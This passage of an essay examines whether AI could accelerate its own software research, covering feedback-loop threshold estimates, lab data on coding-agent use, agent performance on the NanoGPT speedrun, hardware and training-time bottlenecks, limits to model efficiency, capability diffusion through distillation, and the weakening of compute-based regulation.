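Forethought's condition assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, study the present situation, in which people still do much of it. They ask whether progress in AI capability would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. That happens if

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from software > 1

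The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last factor is the 6.5 points mentioned above. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. One well-known study from about that time found that AI slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain came from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point added about 9%. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

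The 9% is probably too high, because staff estimated their own productivity and finishing individual tasks faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would come to only 2–4% per point.

The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below their 9% estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster, especially as developers run more AI agents, which would push the threshold back up. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore looks unlikely at present under this calculation, but plausible changes to the inputs would reverse that conclusion.

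A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. With the 9% estimate, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, so each software improvement leads to a second about 0.56 times as large, then a third about 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on. Together they add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. If these figures stayed constant, software would improve more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help, but keeping up that pace would still require growing inputs from outside the loop.

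### What the laboratories have measured

The developers' own figures show rapid growth in their use of AI for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because agents can write long programs that add little.

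Anthropic also compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research, which is a measurement closer to research itself. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a real improvement, though choosing the next step is only part of running a project.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He suspects the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they don't measure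 research output.

Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and they wrote in a METR note (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

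### How much would cheaper reasoning speed up research?

Research uses computation to run experiments and AI agents. More efficient reasoning mainly helps with the agents, so its effect depends on their share of the research budget. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If agents account for 10% of spending and that share stays fixed, making them ten times as efficient multiplies research effort by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. If they account for half, it multiplies research effort by about 3.2.

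Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research and development compute goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model. The share going to agents has clearly grown since then, so each further gain in reasoning efficiency should matter more than it would have two years ago.

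Agents must also be able to use the extra reasoning well. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The estimate is very uncertain, and much of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the program and up to $10,000 each.

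The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If an agent stops making progress after $3,000, making its reasoning ten times cheaper means it stops making progress after $300. The developer saves $2,700 but gets no further improvement from that run.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. On this view, the important question is whether more capable models can find improvements that current agents can't. More efficient reasoning helps indirectly if developers use the savings to train such models. However, the NanoGPT result covers one heavily optimized task, and agents might find more to improve in newer areas of research.

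### Do experiments need more hardware?

Ten times as many AI researchers would not make ten times as much progress if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. This is a serious objection to the idea that software alone could cause an explosion. Forethought gives several replies:

- More efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the same hardware can run more of them.
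- Researchers can often predict the results of large training runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.
- Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, catch mistakes before they start, and stop them as soon as the result is clear.
- Researchers could concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and tools.

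These are all plausible, but the second depends on small experiments being a good guide to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms paid off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues show what could go wrong with an extreme example, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A beyond 100 achieves nothing until the developer gets more hardware.

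The real relationship is surely less extreme. Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. Past data can't show how well that search would go.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wide disagreement among experts on these questions and calls for new experiments to resolve it. An AI company could, for example, randomly give some research teams more people and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this test ideal but expensive, and suggest asking research managers as a cheaper alternative.

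Training time is another obstacle because the most powerful models take months to train. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the developer could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

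### Faster progress at some things

AI might speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take half the computation, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient. The total computation falls by only about half, because the other process still takes as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven gains to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the slowest part limits it.

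AI capability could also grow quickly in areas where computers can check the answers, such as code and mathematics, and more slowly elsewhere. A system could then become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming as good at running a business or treating patients. Yet *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an almost default story of AI progress in which general superintelligence soon follows automated AI research. Reed also notes that the AI industry, which once stood out for pursuing general intelligence, now concentrates on coding and AI research.

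Progress is especially likely to be uneven with today's small reasoning models. VibeThinker-3B is far better at contest mathematics than at science, and its training depended on problems with answers that a program could check. If developers used the same method on a larger scale, they might have plentiful, inexpensive AI for mathematics and programming before they had inexpensive AI for general research. But gains in one area can improve others. A system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

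### How far could efficiency go?

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, a developer can shrink a model only so far without losing some of them. Suppose a model has 1,000 billion parameters, and 600 billion of them store facts. The table shows how much smaller the model could become.

| Parameters for facts | Parameters for everything else | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 billion | 400 billion | 1,000 billion | None |
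| 600 billion | 40 billion | 640 billion | 1.56-fold |
| 600 billion | 0 | 600 billion | 1.67-fold |
| 60 billion | 40 billion | 100 billion | 10-fold |

Even if reasoning took no space at all, the model would be only 1.67 times smaller. To shrink it further, the developer has to take facts out of the model. In the last row, the model looks up nine-tenths of its facts, and a tenfold improvement in everything else makes the whole model ten times smaller.

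The limit is less strict than it looks. At 2 bits per parameter, 600 billion parameters could hold 150 gigabytes of facts, more than 80 times as much as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. A model that used that much space for facts would either store a very large number of obscure ones or store facts inefficiently. Better training data could help in both cases.

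Facts also add much more to a model's memory needs than to its computation, because a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 can store them in parameters it doesn't use for most tokens. If running more copies depends mainly on computation, incompressible facts are a smaller obstacle than they appear to be in the table.

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much more efficient training could become. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At his central figure, a person's first 20 years take about 6 × 10²³ operations. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 60 times as many. Across Carlsmith's range, the ratio runs from less than 1 to 6,000. Forethought expects the first systems that can automate AI research to need orders of magnitude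 more computation than a person uses growing up, which would leave considerable room for improvement.

The same comparison gives no reason to expect large reductions in the computation needed to run a model. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 10¹² operations a second to write ten words a second, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The brain does many other things at the same time, such as seeing and controlling the body, so it may be a poor standard for how much computation reasoning alone requires.

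Physics also sets a very distant limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limits the energy efficiency of ordinary chips, but does not set a minimum number of operations for a piece of reasoning. Forethought acknowledges that returns to software research on fixed hardware must eventually fall to zero, but nobody knows how far above human ability that point lies.

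### Who gains from cheaper reasoning?

More efficient reasoning lets people run capable models on ordinary devices. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 336 gigabytes at the same precision and needs a server. Once a developer publishes a small model's weights, the developer can't control who runs it or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

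Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and it lets those with the most compute reach a higher one (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others get them later.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's current model. If it falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated for developers who can copy known methods, the delay is about seven to ten months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, as measured by the Epoch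 Capabilities Index. That is shorter than either calculation implies, perhaps because the strongest open developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, since developers can train models to do well on them.

Distillation can shorten the delay further, with or without the leader's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach its small models to reason. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the companies' models. But the accusation fits the evidence that a developer with a well-pretrained model can copy a way of reasoning for a small fraction of what it cost to develop.

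Leading companies can hide a model's chain of thought and block suspicious accounts, but they can't easily stop distillation altogether, because a competitor may ask similar questions to a paying customer. Distillation therefore weakens the protection that a company or country gets from having more chips. Some protection remains, because the follower still needs a strong model to train and can only copy what the leader has already released.

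Efficiency gains are a problem for rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take only 10²⁴ about two years later. VibeThinker-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, can already rival much larger models in at least some kinds of reasoning. Pretraining a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, about a twenty-eighth of the threshold.

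A fixed threshold can still identify the developers likely to reach a new capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more of the later models, but also many that pose no particular danger. Forethought expects measures based on compute to go out of date very quickly if AI starts to speed up its own software progress. It recommends that companies measure that progress, report it to trusted outsiders, and test whether new models can do AI research on their own. It also suggests they commit to having specific safeguards in place before AI pushes software progress past a set pace, such as five times the recent rate.
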